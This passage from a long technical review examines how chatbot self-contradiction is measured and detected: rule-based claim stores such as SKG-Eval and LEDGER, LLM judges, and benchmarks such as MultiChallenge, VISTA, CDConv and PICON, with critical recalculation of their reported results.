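
The gate also means that a conflict's confidence value makes little difference. Every reported conflict fails the turn, because even the lowest confidence in the list of rules, 0.45, gives a logic score of only 0.55. A vague suspicion of drift therefore has almost the same effect as a flat denial of an earlier claim.

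### Agreement with human ratings

Shil and Samui compared SKG-Eval with human ratings on MT-Bench, a benchmark of short open-ended conversations, and on MultiChallenge. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations. One version of the GPT-4o judge received only the latest message and reply, while the other received the whole conversation.

| Evaluator | MT-Bench turns | MT-Bench conversations | MultiChallenge turns | MultiChallenge conversations |
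|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest turn only | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| SKG-Eval | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The lead of 0.13 on MultiChallenge conversations is large, but part of it may come from what the raters were looking for. The instructions for human raters listed SKG-Eval's three scores (relevance, historical consistency and logical coherence), as well as the severity of contradictions and usefulness. GPT-4o's prompt was more general and included an instruction to penalise factual errors, so GPT-4o could mark down a consistent but false reply for a reason that wasn't on the raters' list.

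The rules themselves account for only some of the lead over GPT-4o. When Shil and Samui replaced them with an NLI model, the correlation on MultiChallenge conversations fell from 0.74 to 0.65, still above GPT-4o's 0.61. They didn't try removing the contradiction check altogether. An NLI model that raises many false alarms could be worse than no check, so the experiment shows that the rules beat this NLI model but not how much they contribute.

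Only 50 of the 273 test conversations in *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) test whether a chatbot stays consistent with its own earlier replies. The others test whether it follows earlier instructions, remembers details about the user or edits the right version of a document.

One of the consistency tests involves a contradiction that the rules can miss. A chatbot has explained that the next step after connecting an e-reader to Wi-Fi is to register it. The user later asks it to confirm that, now the e-reader is connected, all that's left is to choose a book. Most of the models agreed. If the reply is just "Yes, exactly", an extractor limited to explicit claims has nothing to store, and the rules have no negation or number to find.

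Shil and Samui report that SKG-Eval's correlation stays stable as MultiChallenge conversations get longer, with groups for 11 to 20 turns, 21 to 30 turns and 31 or more. But Sirdeshmukh and colleagues report that the conversations have at most 10 turns and average 5. Counting the user's and chatbot's messages separately would explain some of the difference, but not conversations of more than 30 turns. Shil and Samui generated new replies to the same user messages, which wouldn't make the conversations longer. Without an explanation, these results are poor evidence about long conversations.

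The way a judge model is questioned can matter more than which model is used. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave GPT-4o and Claude the whole conversation and asked whether the final reply passed. The models' verdicts matched those of human raters only about 37% of the time. When the judge was given just the final reply and a yes-or-no question written for that case, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts, agreement rose to about 94%. It was equally high on the consistency tests.

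Human raters failed about three quarters of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 75% of the time. The judges agreed only 37% of the time, so they must have passed many bad replies. A person had to write each of the better questions, which isn't practical for a live chatbot. But a system could use a claim store to produce similar questions by showing a judge two earlier statements and asking whether both can be true. SKG-Eval's comparison with GPT-4o doesn't include a judge that was asked such a specific question.

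### The probe conversations

To test the rules more directly, Shil and Samui wrote a set of six conversations called SKG-Probe. One has a negation, one a pair of opposites, one a changed number, two have drift and one has a revision that the program should ignore. They report F1 scores for the first five types, given here as percentages:

| Evaluator | Negation | Opposites | Numbers | Moderate drift | Strong drift | Mean |
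|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest turn only | 49 | 47 | 34 | 51 | 58 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 62 | 59 | 47 | 64 | 70 | 60.4 |
| SKG-Eval | 89 | 77 | 71 | 80 | 82 | 79.8 |

Switching off the negation rule lowered the negation score from 89 to 41. Switching off the number rule lowered the score for numbers from 71 to 49, and removing the dictionary of opposites lowered the score for opposites from 77 to 53. The other scores hardly changed each time. So the rules do the jobs they were designed for, at least on conversations written to test them.

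The main weakness of the test is that the same people wrote the rules and the contradictions. In the example for the dictionary of opposites, watering "increases" and later "decreases" soil moisture, and the dictionary contains that exact pair of words. A fairer test would use contradictions written by people who hadn't read the rules or, better still, ones that chatbots produced in ordinary use.

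Some of the examples still don't fit their rules. In the number example, someone says "I own 3 dogs" and later "I own 1 dog". The program ignores the shared subject, "I", as too generic, so it compares the two claims only if the extractor gives the speaker a name or the program merges "3 dogs" with "1 dog".

The example of strong drift is "I wash dirty dishes" followed by "I sweep the kitchen floor". Shil and Samui present this as a change of direction that the program should detect. Detecting it may be useful for rating a conversation, but a checker that reports it as a contradiction is wrong, because the same person can do both. The two drift columns are therefore weak evidence of how well the program finds contradictions.

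The scores also can't come from one planted failure in each conversation. With a single failure, F1 is 0 if the program misses it, 1 if it finds it without false alarms, and at most 0.67 if it finds it with false alarms, so a score of 0.89 isn't possible. Shil and Samui may have combined results from several models or repeated runs, but they don't say how many cases each score covers, so it's hard to judge their claim that the gains on numbers and opposites are statistically significant.

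GPT-4o has a mean F1 of 47.8 when it reads only the latest turn, even though it can't compare a reply with anything earlier. A program that flagged every reply would get about the same score if 31% of the replies contained a planted failure. With the whole conversation, GPT-4o scores only slightly higher.

Shil and Samui prompt GPT-4o for a single rating from 1 to 5 with no explanation. The prompt mentions contradictions as one reason for a low rating but doesn't tell the model to look for them, and the paper gives no rule for turning ratings into reports of contradictions. GPT-4o is from 2024 and well behind current models. A newer model with a more specific prompt could narrow or close the 19-point gap.

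The revision conversation has no F1 score, and the experiments that switch off parts of the system don't include the revision filter. So there is no published figure for how often the filter recognises a revision or hides a real contradiction.

Shil and Samui also had six chatbots reply to the probe conversations and compared three rankings of the results. People ranked the models in the order shown here:

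| Model | SKG-Eval score | Judge's score | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.766 | 0.988 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.756 | 0.954 | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.742 | 0.971 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.741 | 0.994 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.734 | 0.962 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.951 | 6 |

SKG-Eval's ranking of the models matches the human ranking exactly. For the judge, the paper reports a Kendall's tau of 0.73. Tau is the number of model pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The judge orders 10 of the 15 pairs correctly and 5 incorrectly, so its tau should be (10 − 5) / 15, or about 0.33.

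The mistake inflates the judge's result rather than SKG-Eval's, but it suggests that nobody checked the table carefully. With only six models, a random order would reach 0.33 or higher almost a quarter of the time, and SKG-Eval's perfect result depends on a difference of 0.001 between MiniMax and Llama. Several models also had almost perfect logic scores, so much of the ranking must come from relevance and connection to earlier turns, with contradictions playing a small part.

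### What happens when people label the errors

Another rule-based checker shows how misleading planted errors can be. *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) checks chatbots that make bookings or handle support requests. Its program is given a record of details, such as the destination and number of passengers, from before and after each turn. It therefore avoids one of SKG-Eval's main difficulties, extracting those details from the conversation.

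It checks for four chatbot failures: ignoring a detail the user gave, asking for the wrong detail next, confirming a booking too early, and recording something nobody said. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a small NLI model handles most of the others. When a component's result is uncertain, it can abstain and pass the case on, optionally to a large language model. SKG-Eval's guards also abstain, but they drop the pair instead of passing it to a second checker.

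Khoury and colleagues planted failures in existing conversations and tested the program without the optional language model. They compared it with the best of several judges based on GPT-4.1:

| Test set | Rules and small NLI model (F1) | Best GPT-4.1 judge (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, four kinds of failure | 0.866 | 0.797 |
| MultiWOZ, unsupported details only | 0.920 | 0.923 |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue | 0.864 | 0.789 |
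| Action-Based Conversations | 0.929 | 0.873 |

The rules look better on three of the four sets, but only the result on Schema-Guided Dialogue remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Khoury and colleagues acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because for three kinds of failure the program checks the same condition that was used to plant the error.

Two people then labelled 200 turns without knowing which contained planted failures, and they agreed on 194. Against those labels, the best judge had an F1 of 0.904 and the rules had 0.825, a statistically significant difference.

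Almost all of the gap came from ignored details, where people agreed with only 1 of the 30 planted failures. They may not have noticed that a detail was missing from the record, or may not have thought it mattered. Without these cases, the two methods were effectively tied, at 0.920 for the judge and 0.909 for the rules.

The same program went from ahead to behind when the reference labels changed. SKG-Eval's lead of 79.8 to 60.4 could shrink or reverse in the same way, and Shil and Samui haven't run the equivalent test. Human labels are imperfect, since people can also miss a contradiction between turns that are far apart.

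### Cost, repeatability and common errors

Shil and Samui report that SKG-Eval costs $0.71 for 1,000 turns and takes 0.31 seconds per turn, compared with $27.10 and 1.40 seconds for a GPT-4o judge that reads the whole conversation. The judge also gets more expensive as conversations grow, because it rereads everything each time.

But much of the difference in cost comes from the choice of model. SKG-Eval makes one call per turn to a small open model, while the judge uses a much more expensive model. In tests by Khoury and colleagues, judges cost $4.70 to $8.00 per 1,000 turns with GPT-4.1, which rated each turn six times, and $0.90 to $1.60 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The conversations were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a judge can evidently cost about as much as SKG-Eval. A fair comparison would use the same model for both methods.

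The stronger argument for rules is that people can repeat and inspect the results. With the same triples, embedding model and thresholds, SKG-Eval gives the same scores every time, while GPT-4o's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04. If a developer changes one rule, any change in the results must come from that rule. The extraction step is less repeatable. Shil and Samui reduce its variation by having the model always choose its most likely output, so they call the whole system "quasi-deterministic".

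The idea is older than SKG-Eval. *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* (2022) scored conversations using properties of a graph. It cites five requirements for a good evaluation method: it should be automatic, repeatable and explainable, agree with human judgement, and distinguish between different conversation strategies. The paper claims its method meets the first three. A checker can meet those three and still be wrong. A rule that treats "sells tickets" and "does not refund tickets" as a contradiction will make that mistake every time, but someone can find the rule and fix it.

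In Shil and Samui's error analysis, fragmented claims cause failures because their relations may no longer be similar enough for a rule to apply. Other errors came from ambiguous names, opposites missing from the dictionary, thresholds that didn't suit the case, false reports of drift and misunderstood revisions. They also expect the program to miss contradictions that depend on common sense or specialist knowledge. They don't count how often each error occurred, so a developer can't tell whether a better extractor would fix most errors or only a few.

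The paper includes the extraction prompt and the thresholds, enough to attempt a rough copy of the system. But the printed prompt has no instruction to produce the label that separates statements from advice and hypotheses, so anyone copying the system would have to guess how that safeguard works. Shil and Samui plan to release the code and the probe conversations once the paper is accepted. Nobody else appears to have published a replication.

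## Claim stores compared with reading the whole transcript

Shil and Samui compared SKG-Eval with a GPT-4o judge, but the two methods used different language models, so the comparison couldn't isolate what the store added. *VISTA* includes a better test, which ran four methods with each of five language models on the same 500 dialogues: a claim store alone, the store plus the transcript, the transcript without the store, and a plain LLM judge. With GPT-5, the strongest of the five models, the plain judge did best. Three of the other four did best with the store and transcript together.

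VISTA stores claims as short sentences, such as "The Harbour Museum opens at 9 am". The test is therefore evidence about keeping a list of claims, but not about whether splitting each claim into subject, relation and object would help or hurt.

### How VISTA works

The researchers designed VISTA to check replies against documents that a chatbot has retrieved, such as a museum's visitor leaflet. It handles each reply in four steps:

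1. A language model splits the reply into separate claims, using the earlier conversation to replace pronouns with names. It also writes down anything the reply takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker didn't know.
2. The model labels each claim as verified if the document or the store supports it.
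3. It sorts the remaining claims into four groups: out of scope, contradicted, lacking evidence and abstention.
4. The program adds verified and out-of-scope claims to the store and discards the others.

These invented claims show how the labels work:

| Label | Example | Enters the store? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | "The museum opens at 9 am" (the leaflet gives the same time) | Yes |
| Out of scope | "The ship models are my favourite part" | Yes |
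| Contradicted | "The museum opens at 8 am" (the leaflet gives 9 am) | No |
| Lacking evidence | "The museum has a café" (the leaflet doesn't mention one) | No |
| Abstention | "I don't know whether dogs are allowed" | No |

The store keeps opinions because the chatbot may contradict them later. In the standard version, the model has the transcript only in step 1. In steps 2 and 3 it has the claim, the document and the store, so any context that step 1 leaves out is lost.

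Extracting and checking claims takes roughly seven model calls per reply, compared with one for a judge that reads the whole transcript. This estimate is based on the researchers' annotated sample, in which replies contained 3.9 claims on average and about half of the claims weren't verifiable.

The store made almost no difference for VISTA's original purpose. On FaithDial, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia passages, VISTA with DeepSeek-V3 correctly classified 81.70% of replies as supported or not with the store, and 81.74% without it. Removing the earlier conversation from step 1 lowered the score more, to 77.24%. The store did help in a few cases. One reply called Elvis the king of rock and roll, but the retrieved document was about Michael Jackson, so only a claim stored from an earlier turn could support it.

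### How far people agree on the claims

Three linguistics students annotated 227 replies from 140 conversations. DeepSeek-V3 drafted a list of claims for each reply, and the students could edit, delete or add claims before labelling them. The final set contains 888 claims.

On average, two students' lists matched with an F1 of 0.86. The equivalent figure for whole triples in the study by Vossen and colleagues was 0.773, so people may find it easier to agree on sentences than on triples. But the students all started from the same draft, which probably raised their agreement. The students also tended to give matching claims the same label, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

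These figures are weak evidence about contradictions, because only eight of the 888 claims ended up labeled as contradicted. The researchers had deliberately included 20 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3 reported a contradiction, but the students confirmed a contradiction in at most eight of them. GPT-5 found six of the eight contradicted claims but gave the same label to 22 others, for a precision of 21%.

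### The contradiction test

Because contradictions were so rare in this sample, the VISTA researchers turned to a dataset built around them. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, had collected contradictory replies that language models produced, instead of asking people to write them. The test used 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts an earlier turn and 250 without a contradiction. The table gives F1 scores as percentages:

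| Model | Store alone | Store and transcript | Transcript, no store | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

In the first three columns, the model still splits the latest reply into claims and checks them one at a time, while the judge assesses the reply as a whole.

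F1 is a slightly misleading measure here. A program that reported a contradiction in every dialogue would score 66.7, about the same as Llama's judge, which did almost exactly that. DeepSeek's judge scored less than 66.7 even though it classified 72% of the dialogues correctly. It is more informative to convert the published precision and recall figures into counts:

| Model | Contradictions found, store and transcript | False alarms, store and transcript | Contradictions found, judge | False alarms, judge |
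|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 216 | 36 | 217 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 207 | 48 | 159 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 153 | 18 | 130 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 194 | 76 | 187 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 37 | 236 | 219 |

With GPT-5, the judge found almost the same number of contradictions as the store and transcript, which produced 16 more false alarms. These extra false alarms would matter in ordinary use, where contradictions are much rarer. If contradictions appeared in about 4% of messages, as in the chatbot logs that Nie and colleagues examined, about one in three of the judge's reports would be right, compared with one in five for the store and transcript.

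The store helped the weaker models more. When DeepSeek-V3 already had the transcript, adding the store raised the number of contradictions it found from 84 to 153, but also produced 16 more false alarms. With the store, GPT-4o found 15 more contradictions and raised 14 fewer false alarms, while GPT-5 found only two more contradictions. The researchers suggest that weaker models have trouble picking out the relevant earlier statements from a transcript, and that a list of claims partly does this for them. The results fit that explanation, but only five models were tested.

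Splitting the reply into claims didn't seem to help by itself. For every model except Qwen, the plain judge classified more dialogues correctly than the version that used claims and a transcript but no store. With GPT-4o, that version raised 62 false alarms, compared with the plain judge's 18, perhaps because each extra claim is another chance for a false alarm.

GPT-5's judge got 17 more dialogues right than the store and transcript did, but some of that gap could be chance. The judge prompt in the paper's appendix is for checking whether retrieved documents support an answer. These dialogues have no documents, so the researchers presumably used a different prompt, and its wording could easily change the results. They ran GPT-5 with default or low reasoning settings, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. If the trend across these five models continues, a store would add even less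 to a current frontier model that already has the transcript.

### Why the store alone missed so many contradictions

Without the transcript, GPT-5 found only 38 of the 250 contradictions and Llama found two. The researchers attribute this to lost context. Their example has two claims, that the assistant's brother lives out of town and that the assistant's brother lives in the city. Both are clearly about the same brother in the conversation, but without that context they could be about two brothers, so a careful model would not report a definite contradiction.

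This is a failure of entity normalisation, and a better store could fix it by giving the brother the same identifier in both claims. VISTA replaces pronouns with names but doesn't keep a list of the people and things mentioned.

Another possible cause is that VISTA discards some claims and so can't compare them with later ones. These dialogues have no documents, so the model may label many ordinary factual claims as lacking evidence, which leads the program to discard them.

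Discarded claims could explain some of the missed contradictions but probably not most of them. Many statements about a speaker's own life count as out of scope, so they stay in the store. GPT-4o worked under the same rule and still found 156 contradictions with the store alone. Adding the transcript, which restores both the discarded claims and the missing context, raised that to 207, so discarded claims probably account for at most 51 of GPT-4o's missed contradictions. GPT-5 found 178 more contradictions when the transcript was added. It might have discarded more claims than GPT-4o, but in the annotated sample the two models used the "lacking evidence" label at fairly similar rates, 188 times for GPT-5 and 161 for GPT-4o.

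The instructions for step 3 may matter more. They define a contradicted claim as one that the reference text explicitly contradicts. Another line tells the model to use the store to check for contradictions with the earlier conversation, but none of the worked examples shows this. The prompt also lists personal experiences as "out of scope". When there is no reference text, a literal reading of the definition gives little basis for labeling any claim as contradicted. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, possibly because it followed the instructions more closely.

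Three runs without the transcript could easily test these explanations separately. One could keep every claim in the store along with its label, another could change the definition to include conflicts with earlier claims, and a third could give each person an identifier. The researchers didn't try any of these, so GPT-5's score of 24.9 is a poor guide to how well a store designed for finding contradictions would work.

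### Missing context and small changes of wording

*CDConv*, a collection of 12,000 short Chinese conversations from 2022, shows why a program needs context when it extracts claims. In one conversation, a user asks which animals the chatbot likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". The user then asks which animals it dislikes, and it says it dislikes cats but likes all the others. The first answer contradicts the second only when read with the first question. If the extractor has that question, it can store "The chatbot likes cats", and the claims can later be compared without the transcript.

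Two replies can also look contradictory when they are read without the user's questions. A user asks a chatbot whether it likes noodles, and it says, "I love to eat rice!" The user asks, "Don't you like noodles?" and it replies, "I dislike!" The second reply is about noodles, so it doesn't contradict the first.

CDConv first reviewed 200 longer conversations with two chatbots, EVA and PLATO, and found about one contradiction in every 30 turns. To collect more, it used a program to write follow-up messages likely to provoke one, for example by rephrasing the previous question or replacing a word with its opposite. On average, 30% of EVA's replies to these messages and 19% of PLATO's contradicted the conversation so far.

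The most effective method was to ask about something the user had just said, with rates of 62% and 43%. But these figures include cases that aren't contradictions in the sense used here. In one example, a user mentions that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn and then asks when they bloom, and the chatbot says it doesn't know. The chatbot failed to use what the user said, but it didn't make two incompatible claims. Both chatbots also have under 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

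A claim store can miss a contradiction that depends on a qualifier. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on conversations with one planted flaw. In its self-contradiction category, a later reply changes a qualifier or reframes an earlier claim that was correct. A museum chatbot might first say that children get in free only on Sundays, and later that they get in free at weekends. If the store leaves out the days and records both claims as (children, pay, nothing), they become identical, and checking the store won't reveal the contradiction.

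GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations based on the same document, one with a flaw in a single turn and one without. The seven kinds of flaw included evasive answers and forgotten instructions. A judge got credit only if it identified the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. This rule is sensible because a judge could otherwise do well by guessing. Automatic checks and other filtering left 652 of the 1,200 generated pairs.

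Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of a correct verdict on the same pair. Ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the best judge had nearly 1,000 times the odds of the worst. Any comparison between a claim store and "an LLM judge" therefore depends heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-5.5 came second, but it had also written and checked the test. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, Gemini stayed first, Opus rose from eleventh to third, and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh.

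Tang and colleagues tried four new prompts with Opus 4.7, including one with decision rules and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but none made it as accurate as the older Opus 4.6. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had far more success with case-specific questions, but RankJudge didn't test anything similar. RankJudge's ratings also combine all seven flaws, so they don't directly measure how well the judges find contradictions.

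*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) examines single replies from mental health chatbots. A language model extracts the factual statements in a reply, compares them in pairs and gives a contradiction score from 1 to 10. A small classifier combines this score with others, such as those for mentions of invented drugs and for professional tone.

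On Hussain and colleagues' own data, the classifier detected hallucinations with an F1 of 0.717, while GPT-4o mini acting as a judge scored 0.169. Extracting statements doesn't seem to explain the gap. A classifier that used only simple text statistics, such as reply length and the number of hedging words, scored 0.661. When the researchers removed one score at a time, the contradiction score wasn't among the five whose removal reduced performance the most.

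Their F1 for GPT-5 as a judge is even lower, at 0.15, but it isn't comparable with the classifier's. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 93.6% and a precision of 14.6%, which is possible only if hallucinations were rare in its test set. The classifier's figures fit a set in which about half the replies contained a hallucination, which makes a high F1 much easier to reach.

### Questioning models to bring out contradictions

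A chatbot may never return to a topic on which it would contradict itself. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method borrowed from police interrogation. It asks linked follow-up questions, checks the answers against outside facts, and repeats earlier questions.

The study included interviews with eight groups of chatbots playing characters, ten characters per group, and with 63 people who answered as themselves. Every interview began with ten basic questions about facts such as year of birth and number of children. GPT-5 then asked 40 follow-up questions based on the answers, and the interview ended with the ten basic questions again.

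The system extracts claims only for web checks of facts about places, organisations and other named things. To find contradictions, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each answer with all the earlier ones in the transcript. An advantage of this method is that it can catch conflicts involving several answers. For example, one character named a spouse, said the spouse died in 2004, and later gave 2018 as the date on their marriage certificate.

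| Group | Answers that contradicted earlier ones | Answers that addressed the question | Repeated questions with matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 86% | 94% |
| Nemotron | 3% | 71% | 93% |
| Descriptive Persona | 3% | 60% | 98% |
| DeepPersona | 2% | 62% | 89% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 2% | 38% | 95% |
| Consistent LLM | 4% | 20% | 14% |
| Human Simulacra | 12% | 74% | 83% |
| Character.ai | 25% | 81% | 46% |
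| OpenCharacter | 46% | 11% | 14% |

Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did, but all five also gave fewer real answers. A chatbot that dodges questions makes few claims it could later contradict. In the clearest example, Consistent LLM, only 4% of answers counted as contradictions, yet 86% didn't match when it was asked the same ten questions again. Any contradiction rate should therefore come with a measure of how much the chatbot said.

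The repeated questions are also the part of the test best suited to a claim store. In one case, a character's year of birth changed from 1999 to 1944. Year of birth is an exclusive relation with a simple value, so ordinary code could find this conflict once an extractor had recorded both answers.

The 6% rate for people is surprisingly high, at about three contradictions per interview. People don't usually forget basic facts about their own lives that often. Some of the contradictions were probably careless answers, and others may have been false alarms. The evaluator's prompt includes instructions to choose an interpretation without a conflict where possible, and not to assume that someone owns a car because they say "I don't drive my car". But it has no clear exception for open corrections, so the evaluator might have counted a contradiction when a person fixed a typing mistake.

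Kim and colleagues checked the evaluator on 200 answers from four interviews. Gwet's AC1, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.829 between the evaluator and human annotators and 0.885 among the annotators. That is good agreement, but an error rate of a few percent would still be enough to obscure the difference between people and the more consistent chatbots.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, looked for inconsistency that may never appear in the conversation. A model receives a list of ten numbers between 0 and 99, secretly picks one, and answers yes-or-no questions from another model trying to guess it. After each answer, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy which number it picked. The original conversation continues without this question, so it can't influence later answers.

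They counted how often the number changed from turn to turn. Separately, DeepSeek-V3.1 judged whether the answers in each game contradicted each other:

| Model | Turns on which the number changed | Games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 29% |

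The percentages in the last column are rough estimates, because they are consistent with a sample of only about 21 games per model, and many games shared their opening turns. The paper's formula for this measure gives the share of games without a contradiction, but its table and discussion treat lower figures as better, so the table here does the same.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number every time, but its answers in the game were consistent with each other, so a claim store would correctly report no contradictions. The chosen number doesn't appear in the game, and the model has to come up with it again whenever someone asks. Luo and colleagues found that the number stopped drifting when they put it in the model's context. It is therefore doubtful that the model ever had a stable "belief" to abandon.

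The rules for judging contradictions were much harsher than in PICON. The judge was prompted to treat ambiguous or missing logical steps as potential inconsistencies, which could easily inflate the rates. A program could check this game without a language model by starting with the ten numbers and crossing out those that each answer rules out. If the only numbers above 40 are 47 and 83, answering that the number is above 40 and even leaves no candidates, so the answers must conflict. This is a tiny claim store with complete background knowledge, and it would be exact as long as the program interpreted each question correctly.

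Luo and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to be more consistent. Penalising changes in the probabilities it gave to the ten numbers reduced the share of turns with a change from 37% to 14%, but the judge still found contradictions in every game. Training it on the answers to the researchers' question about its number reduced the share of turns with a change only from 37% to 32%, but lowered the share of games with contradictions from 100% to 14%. A claim store could detect the drop in contradictions but not the drop in probability changes.

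## Claim stores that run over many sessions

A contradiction is easier to recognise when both claims come from one short conversation. Suppose the museum chatbot says in March that the Harbour Museum opens at 9 am, and in November that it opens at 10. The chatbot may have contradicted itself, but the museum may also have changed its hours, or it may open later in winter.

A store that lasts for months also collects claims from more sources, such as documents and the output of other programs, and some sources are more reliable than others. Eventually two entries conflict, and the designer has to decide whether the program keeps one or both.

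### LangChain's conversation graph

An early example is *ConversationKGMemory* in LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. After each exchange, it gives a language model the recent conversation and instructs the model to extract every triple from the last line, using the earlier lines only for reference.

The last line is always the user's. In one of the prompt's examples, the AI says that the favourite food of a comedian called Descartes is baked bean pie. The user replies that Descartes likes to drive antique scooters and play the mandolin. The example output includes the scooters and the mandolin but not the pie. LangChain's published source code works the same way, passing only the user's message to the extractor. The graph therefore contains none of the chatbot's claims and can't be used to check whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

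It would also handle a user's contradictions badly. The code that stores the triples, LangChain's *networkx graph*, records no speaker or date and doesn't check for conflicts. If a user gives the opening time as 9 am and later as 10 am, the graph keeps both times, and the chatbot later receives them with no label showing which is newer. The graph also allows only one relation between any two things, so if a user says that Anna founded the museum and later that she works there, the second triple replaces the first, even though both can be true.

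### How LEDGER decides which value is current

Coding agents are language models that write and run software, often on the same project for months. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for these agents, released in November 2026, in which a language model generates candidate facts and fixed rules determine what happens to them.

Each fact belongs to a slot, which is a subject plus an exclusive relation, such as payments-service/database. Each value the slot has held is an entry with a validity period, which starts when the value appears in a source and ends when a newer value replaces it.

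After each session, a language model reads everything that happened and returns claims, each consisting of an event (such as a message), a slot and a value. It also receives the existing slots and an instruction to reuse their names, but it doesn't always do so. The program standardises only the form of the names, so "inventory" and "inventory-service" can become two slots, and it will miss any conflict between them.

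Two checks catch invented claims. The output format lists the session's events, so a claim can't cite one that doesn't exist. The program then discards any claim whose value doesn't appear in the text of the event it cites, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This second check would still accept a claim that the database is MySQL from the sentence "we don't use MySQL", or a value that belongs to a different service.

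Each source has a trust level. User messages, code changes and the results of tools the agent runs have level 3, documents have level 2, and the assistant's own messages and tool calls have level 1. The program then applies one of five rules to each claim:

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce | The slot has no current value, and the source's trust level is 2 or 3 | Opens an entry |
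| Hold | The slot has no current value, and the source's trust level is 1 | Keeps the value as unconfirmed |
| Restate | The value matches the current one | Adds the source to the entry's provenance |
| Supersede | The value is different, and the source is at least as trusted as the current entry's | Closes the old entry and opens a new one |
| Dispute | The value is different, and the source is less trusted | Keeps the value for audit but never retrieves it |

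Islam and colleagues trace the rules on the database behind a payments service. PostgreSQL is a database program, and a README is a file that describes a software project:

| Day | Source | Claim | Rule and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce: version 14 becomes current |
| 3 | README | Postgres 12 | Dispute: version 12 stays in the audit record only |
| 5 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Restate: the entry gains a second source |
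| 9 | Log of a database upgrade | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersede: version 14 ends on day 9 and version 16 begins |
| 12 | User | "forget the database" | Deletion: the program erases every value and keeps a marker that the slot existed |

On day 10, the program returns PostgreSQL 16 if someone asks which database the service uses, and PostgreSQL 14 if they ask which one it used on day 6. On day 13, it returns no value and reports that the user had the value deleted.

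In this example, LEDGER would have wrongly kept version 14 if the README had been correct and newer than the user's statement. An incorrect log would also have replaced a correct statement from the user. Dates can be wrong too, because a validity period starts when someone reports a change, not when the change happened. If a user says "we migrated last Tuesday", the program dates the change to the day of the message.

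### LEDGER compared with rereading everything

The rules ignore anything that doesn't fit into a slot, so Islam and colleagues also built LEDGER+EP, which adds a keyword search over the raw conversation. LEDGER+EP can run this search only when the ledger has no answer (fallback mode) or always add the search results (augment mode).

They tested both systems on a synthetic coding workload, in which a program generated project histories containing updates, contradictions and deletions. They also used 210 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions for every system. "Full replay" means giving it the entire history, and the held-out histories played no part in LEDGER's design. The middle three columns give the percentage of correct answers:

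| System | Coding, development | Coding, held-out | LongMemEval | Tokens per LongMemEval question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 82.1 | 83.3 | 74.8 | 108,447 |
| Search over raw turns | 74.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 | 1,072 |
| LEDGER | 90.9 | 88.2 | 41.0 | 15 |
| LEDGER+EP, fallback | 94.3 | 91.1 | 70.5 | 593 |
| LEDGER+EP, augment | 94.4 | 91.8 | 74.8 | 1,087 |

On the coding workload, LEDGER+EP in fallback mode beat full replay by 12.2 points on the development histories and 7.8 on the held-out ones. The histories were short, averaging about 1,000 tokens per question with full replay, so length didn't cause full replay's lower scores. Full replay gave 65 answers containing a wrong value, and in 45 of them the model had used an outdated document or the assistant's own guess instead of what the user said.

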